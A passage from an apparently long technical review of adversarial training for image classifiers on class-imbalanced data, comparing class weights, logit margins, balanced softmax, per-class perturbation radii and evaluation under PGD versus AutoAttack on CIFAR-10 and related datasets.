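The theory also suggests a stronger correction than LDAM's. Away from extreme cases, the best ratio grows roughly as $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the minority's share of the data. Making a rare class 100 times rarer multiplies the best ratio by about 10, but it multiplies LDAM's ratio by only 3.2. The relation leaves out a constant, so it does not give an exact ratio for the cats and horses.

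Overfitting is another reason not to rely too much on margins measured during training. In one simulation, with 10,000 examples in 4,000 dimensions and a minority share of 15%, the classifier overfitted and pushed more than half of the minority's training examples to exactly the required margin. Many new minority examples fell closer to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained only the last layer of a network on CIFAR-10 image features. A margin-based loss that trains the whole network can also change the features, which this theory does not cover.

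### Logit margins and weights under adversarial training

Wang and colleagues trained networks with delayed class weights but without SRAT's separation term, which allows a fairly direct comparison of weights with and without margins. On the most imbalanced CIFAR-10 dataset, replacing cross-entropy with LDAM, which adds class-specific margins, raised robust accuracy by 12.9 points on the minority classes and lowered it by 6.8 points on the majority classes. The overall average rose by about three points.

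Balanced softmax has more evidence behind it. If the largest class has 50 times as many images as the smallest, the logit for the correct class on an image from the smallest class must be $\ln 50\approx3.9$ higher than the largest class's logit to get the loss that ordinary cross-entropy gives when the two are equal. An image from the largest class gets that loss when the logit for its class is 3.9 lower than the smallest class's.

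Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, tested this loss on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with that 50-to-1 imbalance. They used the loss to update each network and kept the most robust version saved during training.

| Network and loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cross-entropy | 49.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-18, balanced softmax | 68.9% | 31.8% |
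| WideResNet-34-10, cross-entropy | 59.2% | 27.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, balanced softmax | 73.2% | 32.8% |

Average robustness rose by about six points in both networks, although these averages do not show which classes gained. By comparison, in Li and colleagues' experiments on long-tailed CIFAR-10, effective-number weights added only 0.6 points under AutoAttack, while balanced softmax added about 3.5.

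One likely reason is the size of the gradients. A weight of 50 can make a single rare image count 50 times as much in an update, which may encourage the network to memorise it. With balanced softmax, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit never exceeds 1, no matter how rare the class is. Neither group tested this explanation.

The strength of the offset also matters. Yue and colleagues multiplied it by factors from 0 to 20 and found that robustness on long-tailed CIFAR-10 was highest at 1, the standard setting. On a 100-class dataset, the factor made less difference.

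More margin for the rare classes is not always the aim, though. RoBal, the method that Wu and colleagues developed alongside their comparison of long-tailed losses, combines balanced softmax with an extra margin of

$$m_i=\frac{\tau_m}{s}\log\frac{n_i}{n_{\min}}+m_0.$$

Here $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest class, $s$ is a scaling factor, and $\tau_m$ and $m_0$ are settings. This margin is larger for common classes, the opposite of LDAM's. It is meant to compensate for balanced softmax, which lets common classes have lower logits than rare ones and can therefore leave the network with poor features for the common classes.

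Yue and colleagues added RoBal's components one at a time, using its original training settings. Balanced softmax alone reached 29.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding a classifier based on angles between features and a penalty on how far an attack changes the output lowered this to 28.6%. The extra margin for common classes brought it back to 29.5%. They therefore recommend balanced softmax on its own, which needs about half the training time and memory of the full method.

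### Where balanced softmax falls short

Balanced softmax sets its offsets from class sizes alone, so they don't account for how difficult each class is. In Yue and colleagues' results, cats remained the least robust class even though several other classes had far fewer images.

*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* criticises the loss for leaving rare classes much less robust than common ones. Its remedy first builds a balanced dataset by taking fewer images from the large classes and repeating images from the small ones. With class sizes from 100 to 5,000, its settings give 2,500 images per class. A teacher network trains adversarially on this dataset for 30 epochs. A student network of the same design then trains on the original data with balanced softmax, plus a term that pulls its output on each perturbed image towards the teacher's output on the clean image.

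The table compares three methods on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with a 50-to-1 imbalance. All columns except the last show results for the most robust version saved during training.

| Method | All classes, AutoAttack | All classes, PGD | Smallest class, PGD | Smallest class, PGD, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 27.6% | 29.3% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Balanced softmax | 32.3% | 35.9% | 22.0% | 8.7% |
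| Self-distillation | 34.3% | 38.9% | 36.9% | 36.2% |

Balanced softmax greatly helps the smallest class, but much of the benefit disappears if training continues to the last epoch. Average accuracy under PGD also falls, from 35.9% to 29.4%, and the smallest class loses about twice as much. With self-distillation, neither accuracy changes much.

On a long-tailed dataset with 100 classes and a 10-to-1 imbalance, the student, which combines the teacher with balanced softmax, was more accurate under PGD than either alone. Its accuracy was 17.9% on the ten smallest classes and 22.4% overall, compared with 14.1% and 14.9% for the teacher and 12.4% and 18.0% for balanced softmax. Self-distillation is therefore a useful addition to balanced softmax, and these results are not evidence against using logit margins.

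### Larger training perturbations for weak classes

Changing a class's perturbation radius is different from changing its weight. If the network trains on deer images perturbed by up to 16/255 instead of 8/255, it has to classify a larger region around each image correctly. An attacker limited to 8/255 should then find it harder to reach the decision boundary.

Xu and colleagues tested this as part of Fair Robust Learning, the same training procedure that adjusts class weights by measured error. Their second strategy changes the radius $\epsilon_i$ of each class according to its boundary error on held-out images:

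$$\epsilon_i\leftarrow\epsilon_i\cdot\exp\big(\alpha\,(R_{\text{bndy}}(i)-\tau_2)\big).$$

$R_{\text{bndy}}(i)$ is the class's boundary error, $\tau_2$ is a tolerance of 5% or 7%, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of the change. No radius may exceed 16/255.

They introduced the strategy because putting extra weight on the boundary error for deer had raised the natural error for that class. Increasing the radius for deer to as much as 2.5 times its original size also lowered the boundary error, but without raising the natural error.

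Results on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, with a 5% tolerance and PGD attacks, are less clear. The classes are all the same size, so the "worst" class is the hardest one rather than the rarest. It can also differ between columns, so the natural and boundary errors do not add up to the robust error.

| Adversarial training | Average robust error | Worst-class natural error | Worst-class boundary error | Worst-class robust error |
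|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56.4% | 33.8% | 55.9% | 82.7% |
| Class weights | 57.6% | 22.5% | 54.2% | 73.3% |
| Larger radii | 51.9% | 24.9% | 50.6% | 75.5% |
| Both | 52.7% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 69.5% |

Larger radii reduced the worst boundary error by 5.3 points, compared with 1.7 for weights. But weights reduced natural error more, and the worst class's total robust error was about two points lower with weights than with radii. With the looser tolerance of 7%, the two strategies were almost equal, at 75.2% and 75.1%. On SVHN, radii gave a lower worst-class robust error than weights (67.0% against 69.7%) but a higher average robust error (48.9% against 46.1%). Combining radii and weights gave the lowest worst-class robust error on both datasets.

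Using both on CIFAR-10 raised average natural error from 15.5% to 17.0% but lowered average robust error. Some of the improvement may come from stronger adversarial training in general, because the rule as printed compares each class's boundary error with the tolerance, not with the average across classes. Since the average boundary error was around 40%, the rule would increase the radius for almost every class.

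Another result from the same experiments supports this suspicion. Xu and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES, a method from Zhang and colleagues that adds to the clean loss a penalty on how far an attack can change the network's output. With a strong penalty and no class correction, the worst boundary error was slightly lower than with larger radii, at 49.5%, but the worst class's natural error was much higher, at 39.1%. The average robust error was 49.3%.

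### Weights and radii based on similar classes

Weak classes may need protection mainly from the classes they resemble. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell cats from four other CIFAR-10 classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when the other four were animals, and the highest when they were vehicles.

Lee and colleagues also found that a class's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was closely related to its average distance from the other classes, but not to the variance within the class. This challenges the two-Gaussian models of Tran and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, in which a class is difficult because its images are more spread out.

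Their method, Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial training (DAFA), uses these similarities to set a multiplier for each class. It starts by training the network for 70 epochs, then measures $p_i(j)$, the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ for images of class $i$. All multipliers start at 1. For each pair in which $i$ is the harder class, DAFA adds

$$\lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)$$

to the multiplier of $i$ and subtracts the same amount from that of $j$, where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength.

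For example, suppose images of cats get an average probability of 0.20 for "dog" and 0.02 for "truck", and dogs and trucks get 0.50 and 0.75 for their own classes. With $\lambda=1$, DAFA shifts 0.10 (0.20 × 0.50) from the dogs' multiplier to the cats', but only 0.015 (0.02 × 0.75) from the trucks'. The reduction is larger for dogs because moving the boundary between cats and dogs helps cats most. The multipliers always average 1, so DAFA cannot increase the radius for every class, as Xu and colleagues' rule might.

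DAFA applies each multiplier twice, to the clean loss and to the perturbation radius. Lee and colleagues also tested the two uses separately on CIFAR-10, starting from TRADES. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, but started from networks that learn from a larger teacher's probabilities instead of fixed labels. Their method sharpens these probabilities for classes with above-average error, so that the most probable class gets more of the total, and makes them more even for easier classes.

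| Training method | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: TRADES | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| TRADES with weights | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| TRADES with radii | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| TRADES with both | 49.1% | 30.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues: label distillation | 50.3% | 31.0% |
| Distillation with weights | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| Distillation with weights and radii | 49.2% | 35.0% |

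The two studies had opposite results. In Lee and colleagues' study, weights alone raised worst-class accuracy by 6.8 points and radii alone raised it by 2.3, and both lowered average accuracy by almost the same small amount. In Zhao and colleagues' study, weights raised worst-class accuracy by only 0.8 points, or about eight of the 1,000 test images in that class, and adding radii raised it by another 3.2. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 points with the weights and by another 0.8 when radii were added.

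The starting points could explain much of this. Sharper labels already make the network learn more from weak classes, much as a weight would, so adding weights to label distillation may be partly redundant. Zhao and colleagues also allowed a class's radius to double, and they did not test radii without weights. In DAFA, the same multiplier sets both the weight and the radius, but there is no evidence that increasing each by 20% has an equally strong effect. Neither study shows that radii are generally better than weights, and in both, the worst-class results were best when the two were combined.

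The size of DAFA's advantage also depends on which version of a network the researchers test. Lee and colleagues averaged results over the last five epochs of three training runs and found a gain of 9.2 points over TRADES for the worst class. Zhao and colleagues instead chose the epoch with the best combination of average and worst-class robustness for each method. TRADES reached 25.9% on the worst class and DAFA 29.0%, a gain of 3.1 points, while their average robustness was almost identical at 48.2% and 48.1%.

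On harder datasets, the gains were smaller in absolute terms. Lee and colleagues report that DAFA raised worst-class robust accuracy from 1.3% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100, while the average fell from 25.6% to 25.1%. On STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, the worst class rose from 7.7% to 10.7% and the average fell from 31.4% to 30.0%.

### Radii for rare classes

Most of these radius experiments used classes of equal size, and none set out to test rare classes. Rare classes raise an additional problem, which the one-number model of cats and horses makes visible. Suppose the means are −1 for horses and +1 for cats, both with standard deviation $\sigma$, and cats are $K$ times as common. If training perturbs horses by $\epsilon_h$ and cats by $\epsilon_c$, the best boundary for the perturbed data is at

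$$b=\frac{\epsilon_h-\epsilon_c}{2}-\frac{\sigma^2\ln K}{2-\epsilon_h-\epsilon_c}.$$

The first term moves the boundary away from the horses as their radius grows. But a larger radius also brings the two perturbed classes closer together, which shrinks the second term's denominator, so that term moves the boundary further towards the horses. Reducing the cats' radius instead makes both terms move the boundary away from the horses.

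With $\sigma=0.5$, $K=100$ and a radius of 0.2 for both classes, the boundary is at −0.72, and 44% of horses are misclassified under an attack of size 0.2. Doubling the horses' radius does not move the boundary. Removing the cats' perturbations instead moves it to −0.54 and lowers the horses' error under the same attack to 30%, while the cats' error stays below 1%. So a larger radius for the rare class may achieve little unless the common class also gets a smaller one.

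RobustLT, the method in *Taming the Long Tail*, makes both changes. Its theoretical argument starts from the difference between the robust error that matters on a balanced test and the one that training minimises. For two classes, this difference is

$$\Big(\tfrac12-P_{\text{minority}}\Big)\big(R_{\text{minority}}-R_{\text{majority}}\big),$$

where $P$ is a class's share of the training data and $R$ is its robust error. A network that labels all 5,050 training images as cats has a robust error of 1% on the training mix but 50% on a balanced test, so the difference is 49 points. It disappears when both classes are equally robust. RobustLT therefore adjusts the radii during training to bring the classes' robust errors closer together.

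The method also changes the perturbation strength from one training step to the next, because a second result in the paper gives an upper bound on the final robust error that grows when the adversarial images change sharply between steps. Because RobustLT changes only the perturbations, engineers can combine it with existing adversarial training methods.

The paper's theory also limits how far the radii can move. It considers a linear classifier with robust features, whose class means are at a distance $\mu_1$ from zero, and weaker features, whose means are at a smaller distance $\mu_2$. An attacker whose $\epsilon$ lies between the two can reverse the weaker features on average, but not the robust ones. If a class's training radius also lies between $\mu_2$ and $\mu_1$, training never reduces the classifier's reliance on the robust features and never increases its reliance on the weaker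 ones. This guarantee does not hold for a radius below $\mu_2$. Removing the cats' perturbations entirely, which looked effective in the one-number model, could therefore teach a real network to recognise cats by features that an attacker can easily reverse.

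## How the answer depends on which errors are counted

Reweighting often makes a classifier more robust on rare classes and less robust on common ones, so a verdict on the whole classifier depends on how much each class counts. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, define robust error as

$$R_{\text{rob}}=\sum_c \pi_c R_c,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the data and $R_c$ is the robust error on that class. This frequency-weighted robust error is the chance that the classifier gets a randomly drawn image wrong under attack. The class-averaged robust error gives every class the same share instead, as the balanced error does for clean images. One minus this average is what Wang, Guo and colleagues call balanced robustness.

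Unweighted training on long-tailed data is meant to lower the frequency-weighted error. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) explains that reweighting and re-sampling are attempts to lower the class-averaged error instead. Most of the experiments so far also report class averages, because test sets such as CIFAR-10's have the same number of images in each class.

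### A worked example with unequal class sizes

Suppose horses are normally distributed around −1 and cats around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Cats are ten times as common, and an attacker can move any input by 0.2. Under the earlier formula, $\tfrac12\ln(\rho/K)$, the boundary is at −1.15 without weights and at 0 when horses have a weight of 10.

Without the weight, the classifier gets every horse above −1.15 wrong, which is 56.0% of them. The attacker can push another 7.7%, those between −1.35 and −1.15, across the boundary, so the horses' robust error is 63.7%. For cats, the natural error is 1.6% and the boundary error is 1.0%. With the weight, both classes have a natural error of 15.9% and a boundary error of 5.3%.

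| Measure | No weights | Weight of 10 on horses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error, horses | 63.7% | 21.2% |
| Robust error, cats | 2.6% | 21.2% |
| Robust error, class average | 33.1% | 21.2% |
| Robust error, training frequencies | 8.1% | 21.2% |
| Boundary error, class average | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Boundary error, training frequencies | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The same weight lowers class-averaged robust error by about a third and more than doubles frequency-weighted robust error. If brittleness is defined as boundary error, the weighted classifier is more brittle under either average.

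Class-averaged boundary error rises partly because the unweighted classifier gets so few horses right, and an attacker cannot spoil an answer that is already wrong. Of the horses that each classifier gets right, the attacker can flip 17.5% without weights and 6.3% with them. For cats, the figure rises from 1.0% to 6.3%. With equal numbers of both classes, the share of all correct answers that the attacker can flip barely changes, from 6.1% without weights to 6.3% with them.

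Other class mixes fall between the two averages. Horses make up 9% of the training data. The weight lowers robust error if they make up more than about 30% of the attacked images, but it lowers boundary error only if they make up more than about 64%.

### Why unequal spread gives the opposite result

In the earlier example from Tran and colleagues' theory, the classes were equally common but cats were twice as spread out. Equalising the error rates raised class-averaged robust error from 27.0% to 30.3% in that example, but lowers it from 33.1% to 21.2% in this one.

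The difference depends on whether the classes have equal influence on the boundary before reweighting. A class's influence is its share of the data multiplied by its weight, and class-averaged natural error is lowest when all classes have equal influence. In this example, horses start with a tenth of the cats' influence, so a weight of 10 makes the two equal. When classes are the same size, their influence is already equal, and any extra weight on one of them moves the boundary away from the position that minimizes class-averaged natural error.

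An attack does not change this conclusion. If the classes have equal spread, the attack moves both means inwards by the same amount, so the best boundary for class-averaged robust error is still at the midpoint. If one class is more spread out, the attack moves the best boundary further from the one that equalises the error rates, as Tran and colleagues showed.

Xu and colleagues give an example from real networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tested a standard fairness method that puts extra weight on the class with the highest robust error. Under adversarial training, it lowered the worst class's robust error from 82.7% to 80.1% but raised the average from 56.4% to 58.2%. CIFAR-10's classes are the same size, so the weights were not correcting for class imbalance.

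### Beyond one dimension

The result for unequal class sizes holds for a much larger family of problems. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) covers two normally distributed classes with any number of features and any shared covariance matrix. It shows that the class proportions affect only the position of the most robust boundary, not its direction. A class weight has the same effect as a change in proportions.

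This reduces the problem to one dimension again. Let $g$ be half the distance between the class means that remains after the attack, measured in standard deviations along the best direction. Let $r=K/\rho$ be the class ratio divided by the weight on the minority. If $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$, the robust errors of the most robust classifier are

$$R_{\text{minority}}=\Phi\Big(-g+\frac{\ln r}{2g}\Big),\qquad R_{\text{majority}}=\Phi\Big(-g-\frac{\ln r}{2g}\Big).$$

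The plain average of these two errors is lowest at $r=1$, while the frequency-weighted average is lowest at $r=K$, where there are no weights. Increasing the weight from 1 to $K$ therefore always lowers the plain average and raises the frequency-weighted one, if the attack leaves some distance between the means.

Adversarial training can look better or worse depending on how errors are averaged. In the worked example, minimising robust error without weights moves the boundary from −1.15 to −1.44. Frequency-weighted robust error falls from 8.1% to 7.9%, but the average across classes rises from 33.1% to 37.6% because the horses' robust error reaches 73.9%. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* proves that adversarial training always harms the rare class in this way in such a model. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, with attacks limited to 2/255, average robustness rose even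 though the tail classes became less robust.

Dobriban and colleagues describe the harm as an increase in the effective imbalance. For $\ell_2$ attacks on classes with the same spread in every direction, an attack of size $\epsilon$ changes the best boundary as if the class ratio had risen from $K$ to $K^{1/(1-\epsilon/\|\mu\|)}$, where $\|\mu\|$ is half the distance between the means. In the worked example, this raises a ratio of 10 to about 18. If the classes are equal in size, or the weights fully correct for the imbalance, the ratio stays at 1 and the same boundary minimises both natural and robust error.

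With three classes, the classifier that minimises frequency-weighted robust error may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues consider three bell curves in a row, with 35% of the data in each outer class and 30% in the middle one. Even with this mild imbalance, a classifier that never predicts the middle class, and so misclassifies all of its members, can have a lower robust error than the one that makes the fewest mistakes on clean inputs.

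### Accuracy disparity and the limits of the theory

Average accuracy can hide accuracy disparity, the gap between the classes' accuracies on clean inputs. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) prove that when two normally distributed classes share a covariance matrix but differ in size, the most robust linear classifier always has a larger gap than the most accurate one. In their analysis, robustness usually turns the boundary, which reduces accuracy on both classes. It also shrinks the classifier's parameters relative to the class-size term, so the same imbalance moves the boundary further towards the minority class.

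One of the paper's examples has 52 features, only 4 of them useful against the attack, and a majority-to-minority ratio of about 7.4. The most accurate classifier misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of clean inputs in each class, while the most robust one misclassifies half of the minority class and almost none of the majority.

Hu and colleagues do not add weights, but the effect of doing so can be calculated from their formulas. A weight of 7.4 on the minority class would give both classes a natural error of 2.3%. Class-averaged robust error would fall from 47% to 31%, and frequency-weighted robust error would rise from 12% to 31%, so the two averages move in opposite directions, as they do in one dimension.

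Frequency-weighted error can even fall because a classifier almost never predicts the minority class. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues find that, under a strong enough attack, the most robust classifier's natural error first rises and then falls as the classes become more imbalanced. With means of −1 and +1 and $\epsilon=0.7$, this error is 15.9% for equal classes, 19.8% at a ratio of 2 to 1, and 9.1% at 10 to 1, where the classifier gets 99.8% of the minority class wrong.

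Hu and colleagues also study the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than the normal distribution, and there robustness can have a different effect. If the imbalance is large enough, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one both label everything as the majority class, so robustness no longer affects the accuracy gap. If the means are far enough apart, robustness reduces the gap.

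The effect of weights seems to depend less on the tails of the distributions. If the worked example used Cauchy distributions with the same centres and a scale of 1, the unweighted classifier would label everything a cat. A weight of 10 would lower class-averaged robust error from 50% to 28.5% and raise frequency-weighted robust error from 9.1% to 28.5%.

Hu and colleagues found that the extra accuracy gap from adversarial training grew with the class ratio on MNIST handwritten digits, as the theory for normal distributions predicts. On cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, the extra gap fell almost to zero at ratios of 5 and 10 because the ordinary classifier already misclassified nearly all of the minority class. The experiments measured only clean accuracy and did not include class weights.

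Like Wang and colleagues' lemma, these theorems do not account for the shortage of minority images, so they do not explain why reweighting lowered class-averaged robust accuracy in the harshest of the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier.

### Matching the measure to the threat

*Taming the Long Tail* points out that attackers can deliberately target tail classes, even though these are rare in the training data. When an attacker can choose the class, the relevant measure is the highest robust error of any class. In the worked example, a weight of 10 lowers this error from 63.7% to 21.2%, and no other boundary position lowers it further.

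*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) gives the example of a road-sign classifier that is 99% accurate on average but never recognises a stop sign. The paper's training method draws a class at each step, favouring classes with high recent losses, and trains on perturbed images from that class. It always spreads half of the selection probability evenly, so each CIFAR-10 class has at least a 5% chance of being drawn. On this balanced dataset, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 23.5% to 32.0%, while average robust accuracy fell from 51.4% to 50.1%. The model therefore became more robust to an attacker who picks the weakest class, but slightly less robust to one who picks classes at random.

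If the attacker can also choose the individual image, even a class's robust error understates the risk. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that 90% robust accuracy does not show which images are easiest to attack, and treats a failure at a smaller perturbation as more severe. In the worked example, both classes have some members very close to the boundary wherever it lies, so reweighting gives no protection against this attacker.

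Frequency-weighted error is appropriate when an attacker perturbs whatever images arrive, perhaps by tampering with a camera. The frequencies should reflect how often each class occurs in deployment. If cats are ten times as common as horses there, the weight of 10 is harmful by this measure. If horses were rare in the training set only because photographs of them were hard to collect, the weight may help.

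Some mistakes are also more serious than others. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) gives the example of tumours in medical images, where confusing two benign types matters much less than labelling a malignant tumour benign. An attacker may want to cause as many errors as possible or the most serious ones, and the best attack for one aim may not be the best for the other.

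Researchers usually describe such costs with a matrix that has an entry for each pair of true and predicted classes. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses one to define a robust error that covers only the classes with costly mistakes, and a robust cost that sums the costs of the possible adversarial errors. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) likewise ignores label changes that have no cost. The direction of errors matters particularly for rare classes, because *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) finds that adversarial examples from tail classes are often misclassified as similar head classes, a pattern that per-class accuracy does not show.

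In the worked example, suppose the images the model is used on have the same 10-to-1 ratio as the training data. A weight of 10 then reduces the expected harm under attack if a mistake on a horse is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a mistake on a cat. If it is 100 times as bad, the average harm per 11 images, counting a mistake on a cat as 1, is 64 without weights, 23 with a weight of 10 and 9 with a weight of 100. The best weight in this case depends on how bad each mistake is, and the weight of 10 given by inverse class frequency is much too low.

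## Whether measured gains survive stronger attacks

Measured robustness also depends on the attack. PGD can miss adversarial perturbations, so a correction that makes PGD less effective will look like a gain in robustness even if the decision boundary is no farther from the inputs. Class weights may have this effect. In the most direct comparison, most of the robustness they add under PGD disappears under AutoAttack.

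### One training procedure with many corrections

In that comparison, Wu and colleagues adversarially trained the same wide residual network on long-tailed CIFAR-10, with a 50-to-1 imbalance, and changed only the correction for class size. Some corrections altered the loss or the sampling during training, while others retrained the final layer for one epoch afterwards or adjusted the logits at prediction time. They tuned each method, then measured accuracy on clean images, under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. They ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks because the other two found few additional adversarial examples, so the AutoAttack accuracies may be slightly too high.

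| Correction | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Clean minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 34.2 |
| Class-balanced weights | 64.3% | 34.5% | 29.0% | 35.3 |
| Re-sampling | 58.6% | 25.1% | 24.3% | 34.4 |
| Class margin (LDAM) | 63.2% | 29.8% | 28.7% | 34.5 |
| Class bias (balanced softmax) | 74.5% | 32.5% | 30.6% | 43.9 |
| Classifier re-scaling | 73.8% | 39.1% | 28.2% | 45.6 |

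The last column nearly equals the boundary error. Classifier re-scaling corrects the model at inference time by dividing each class's final-layer weights by a power of the class size.

Weighting raises accuracy by 5.2 points under PGD but by only 0.9 points under AutoAttack. These gains can't be attributed to class weights alone, because Wu and colleagues combined effective-number weights with the focal loss. The smallest class had about 40 times the weight of the largest, and the focal loss also gave more weight to difficult images. Still, the AutoAttack gain is close to the 0.6 points that Li and colleagues measured for effective-number weights.

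Re-sampling does worse than no correction under both attacks and on clean images. The harm seems to come from its effect on the network's features. When Wu and colleagues trained the network normally and used re-sampling only to retrain the final layer for one epoch, clean accuracy rose to 70.9% and AutoAttack accuracy to 28.6%.

The class bias raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 points, the largest gain in the table. But clean accuracy rises by 12.1 points, so an attacker can flip about four in five of the additional correct answers. The corrected network is therefore less brittle when measured by robust error but more brittle when measured by boundary error, which rises by almost ten points. Subtracting the bias from a trained network's logits works about as well as training with it, giving 74.3% clean accuracy and 30.5% under AutoAttack. This suggests that most of the effect comes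 from moving the boundary rather than from learning better features.

Differences of a point or less in this table are not very reliable. In the supplement, Wu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with batches of 128 images instead of 64, which lowered the uncorrected network's AutoAttack accuracy to 26.8%. The weighted loss again added about one point. The gain from the class bias fell from 2.4 points to 1.0, and the small gain from LDAM disappeared.

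### Why the scale of the logits misleads PGD

Classifier re-scaling shows the problem most clearly. It appears to add almost ten points of robustness under PGD and adds almost nothing under AutoAttack.

PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Let $h$ be the features that the network passes to its final layer, $W_i$ the final-layer weights for class $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the network gives to that class. The gradient with respect to the features is

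$$\nabla_h\,\ell=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,(W_i-W_y).$$

Each term pushes the image away from its correct class $y$ and towards another class $i$, and the push is stronger for classes with higher probabilities. This usually works well because the attack concentrates on the class the network is most likely to confuse with the correct one.

Suppose an image of a cat has logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. Multiplying all three by the same constant changes the attack.

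| Logits multiplied by | Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Direction of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33.4%, 33.4%, 33.3% | Half towards dog, half towards truck |
| 1 | 72.1%, 26.5%, 1.3% | 95% towards dog |
| 1,000 | 100%, 0%, 0% | None |

Scaling up the logits makes the gradient vanish. The probability of "dog" is then about $e^{-1000}$, which a computer rounds to zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged.

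Compression averages the attack's directions, so PGD pushes equally towards every wrong class, however far away it is. In feature space, this direction depends only on the correct class and does not change between steps, so Wu and colleagues compare the result to a single-step attack.

Neither change moves the decision boundary. The boundary between cats and dogs is the set of images where $z_{\text{cat}}=z_{\text{dog}}$, and for any positive constant $c$,

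$$c\,z_{\text{cat}}=c\,z_{\text{dog}}\quad\text{exactly when}\quad z_{\text{cat}}=z_{\text{dog}}.$$

The network makes the same predictions, and the smallest perturbation that changes each one is the same size. Only PGD's chance of finding that perturbation differs.

Wu and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying a trained network's final-layer weights by different powers of ten. Clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy did not change. PGD accuracy was lowest near the normal scale and rose when the weights were made larger or smaller. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) reports large changes in PGD accuracy when logits are multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, while an attack designed to be unaffected by logit scale gave stable results.

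Classifier re-scaling both compresses the logits and moves the boundary. Wu and colleagues divide the weights of a class with $n$ images by $n^{0.3}$, which is about 12.9 for 5,000 images and 4.0 for 100. Rare classes' weights are divided by less, which favours those classes and explains the higher clean accuracy. But every class's weights shrink at least fourfold, which weakens the PGD attack.

Wu and colleagues do not explain in detail why PGD also overestimates the robustness of the network with class-balanced weights. The focal loss is one possible cause, because it does little to raise the network's confidence on images it already classifies correctly, which could keep the logits small.

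Other attacks avoid the problem by using a different loss. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one,

$$\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y,$$

which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. It has no exponentials, and *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that this lowers the risk of rounding to zero. AutoAttack's ratio of logit differences goes further, because any common factor cancels. Croce and Hein ran their self-adjusting version of PGD with all three losses on 43 models trained to resist attacks. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.5% with the ratio.

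Several of the reweighting results in earlier sections rely on PGD alone. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, for example, effective-number weights raised average robust accuracy by two to four points in three of four cases. A stronger attack could plausibly remove gains of that size, although those networks did not use the focal loss, so PGD may have overestimated their robustness less. The shift in robustness between classes is less likely to disappear, because the increase from 14% to 42% on the minority classes is much larger than the overestimate in Wu and colleagues' table. More recent work often reports results under both PGD and a stronger attack, and *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) gives separate results for head and tail classes under each.

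### Weights in the attack step

Using the larger batches, Wu and colleagues tried the class-balanced focal loss in the PGD step that generates the training images, in the model update, and in both.

| Where the weighted loss is used | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 62.3% | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| Attack only | 66.8% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Update only | 62.8% | 32.8% | 27.8% |
| Both | 62.8% | 33.3% | 27.9% |

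Using the weighted loss only in the attack raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered robustness under AutoAttack by 5.7 points. Class weights alone should not cause these changes, because they leave the direction of the attack unchanged. The focal part of the loss could change the direction if it treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, as it did when Wu and colleagues tested the focal loss without class weights.

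A weaker training attack also produces higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. With ordinary cross-entropy, training with one large attack step gave 64.9% clean accuracy and 25.4% accuracy under PGD, while ten small steps gave 57.6% and 29.3%. But the modified attack did no harm when the update used the same loss, so a weaker attack alone does not fully explain the pattern.

LDAM was the only correction that worked better when applied in the attack than in the update. Using it in the attack raised AutoAttack accuracy to 28.2%, while using it in the update made no difference.

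### RoBal

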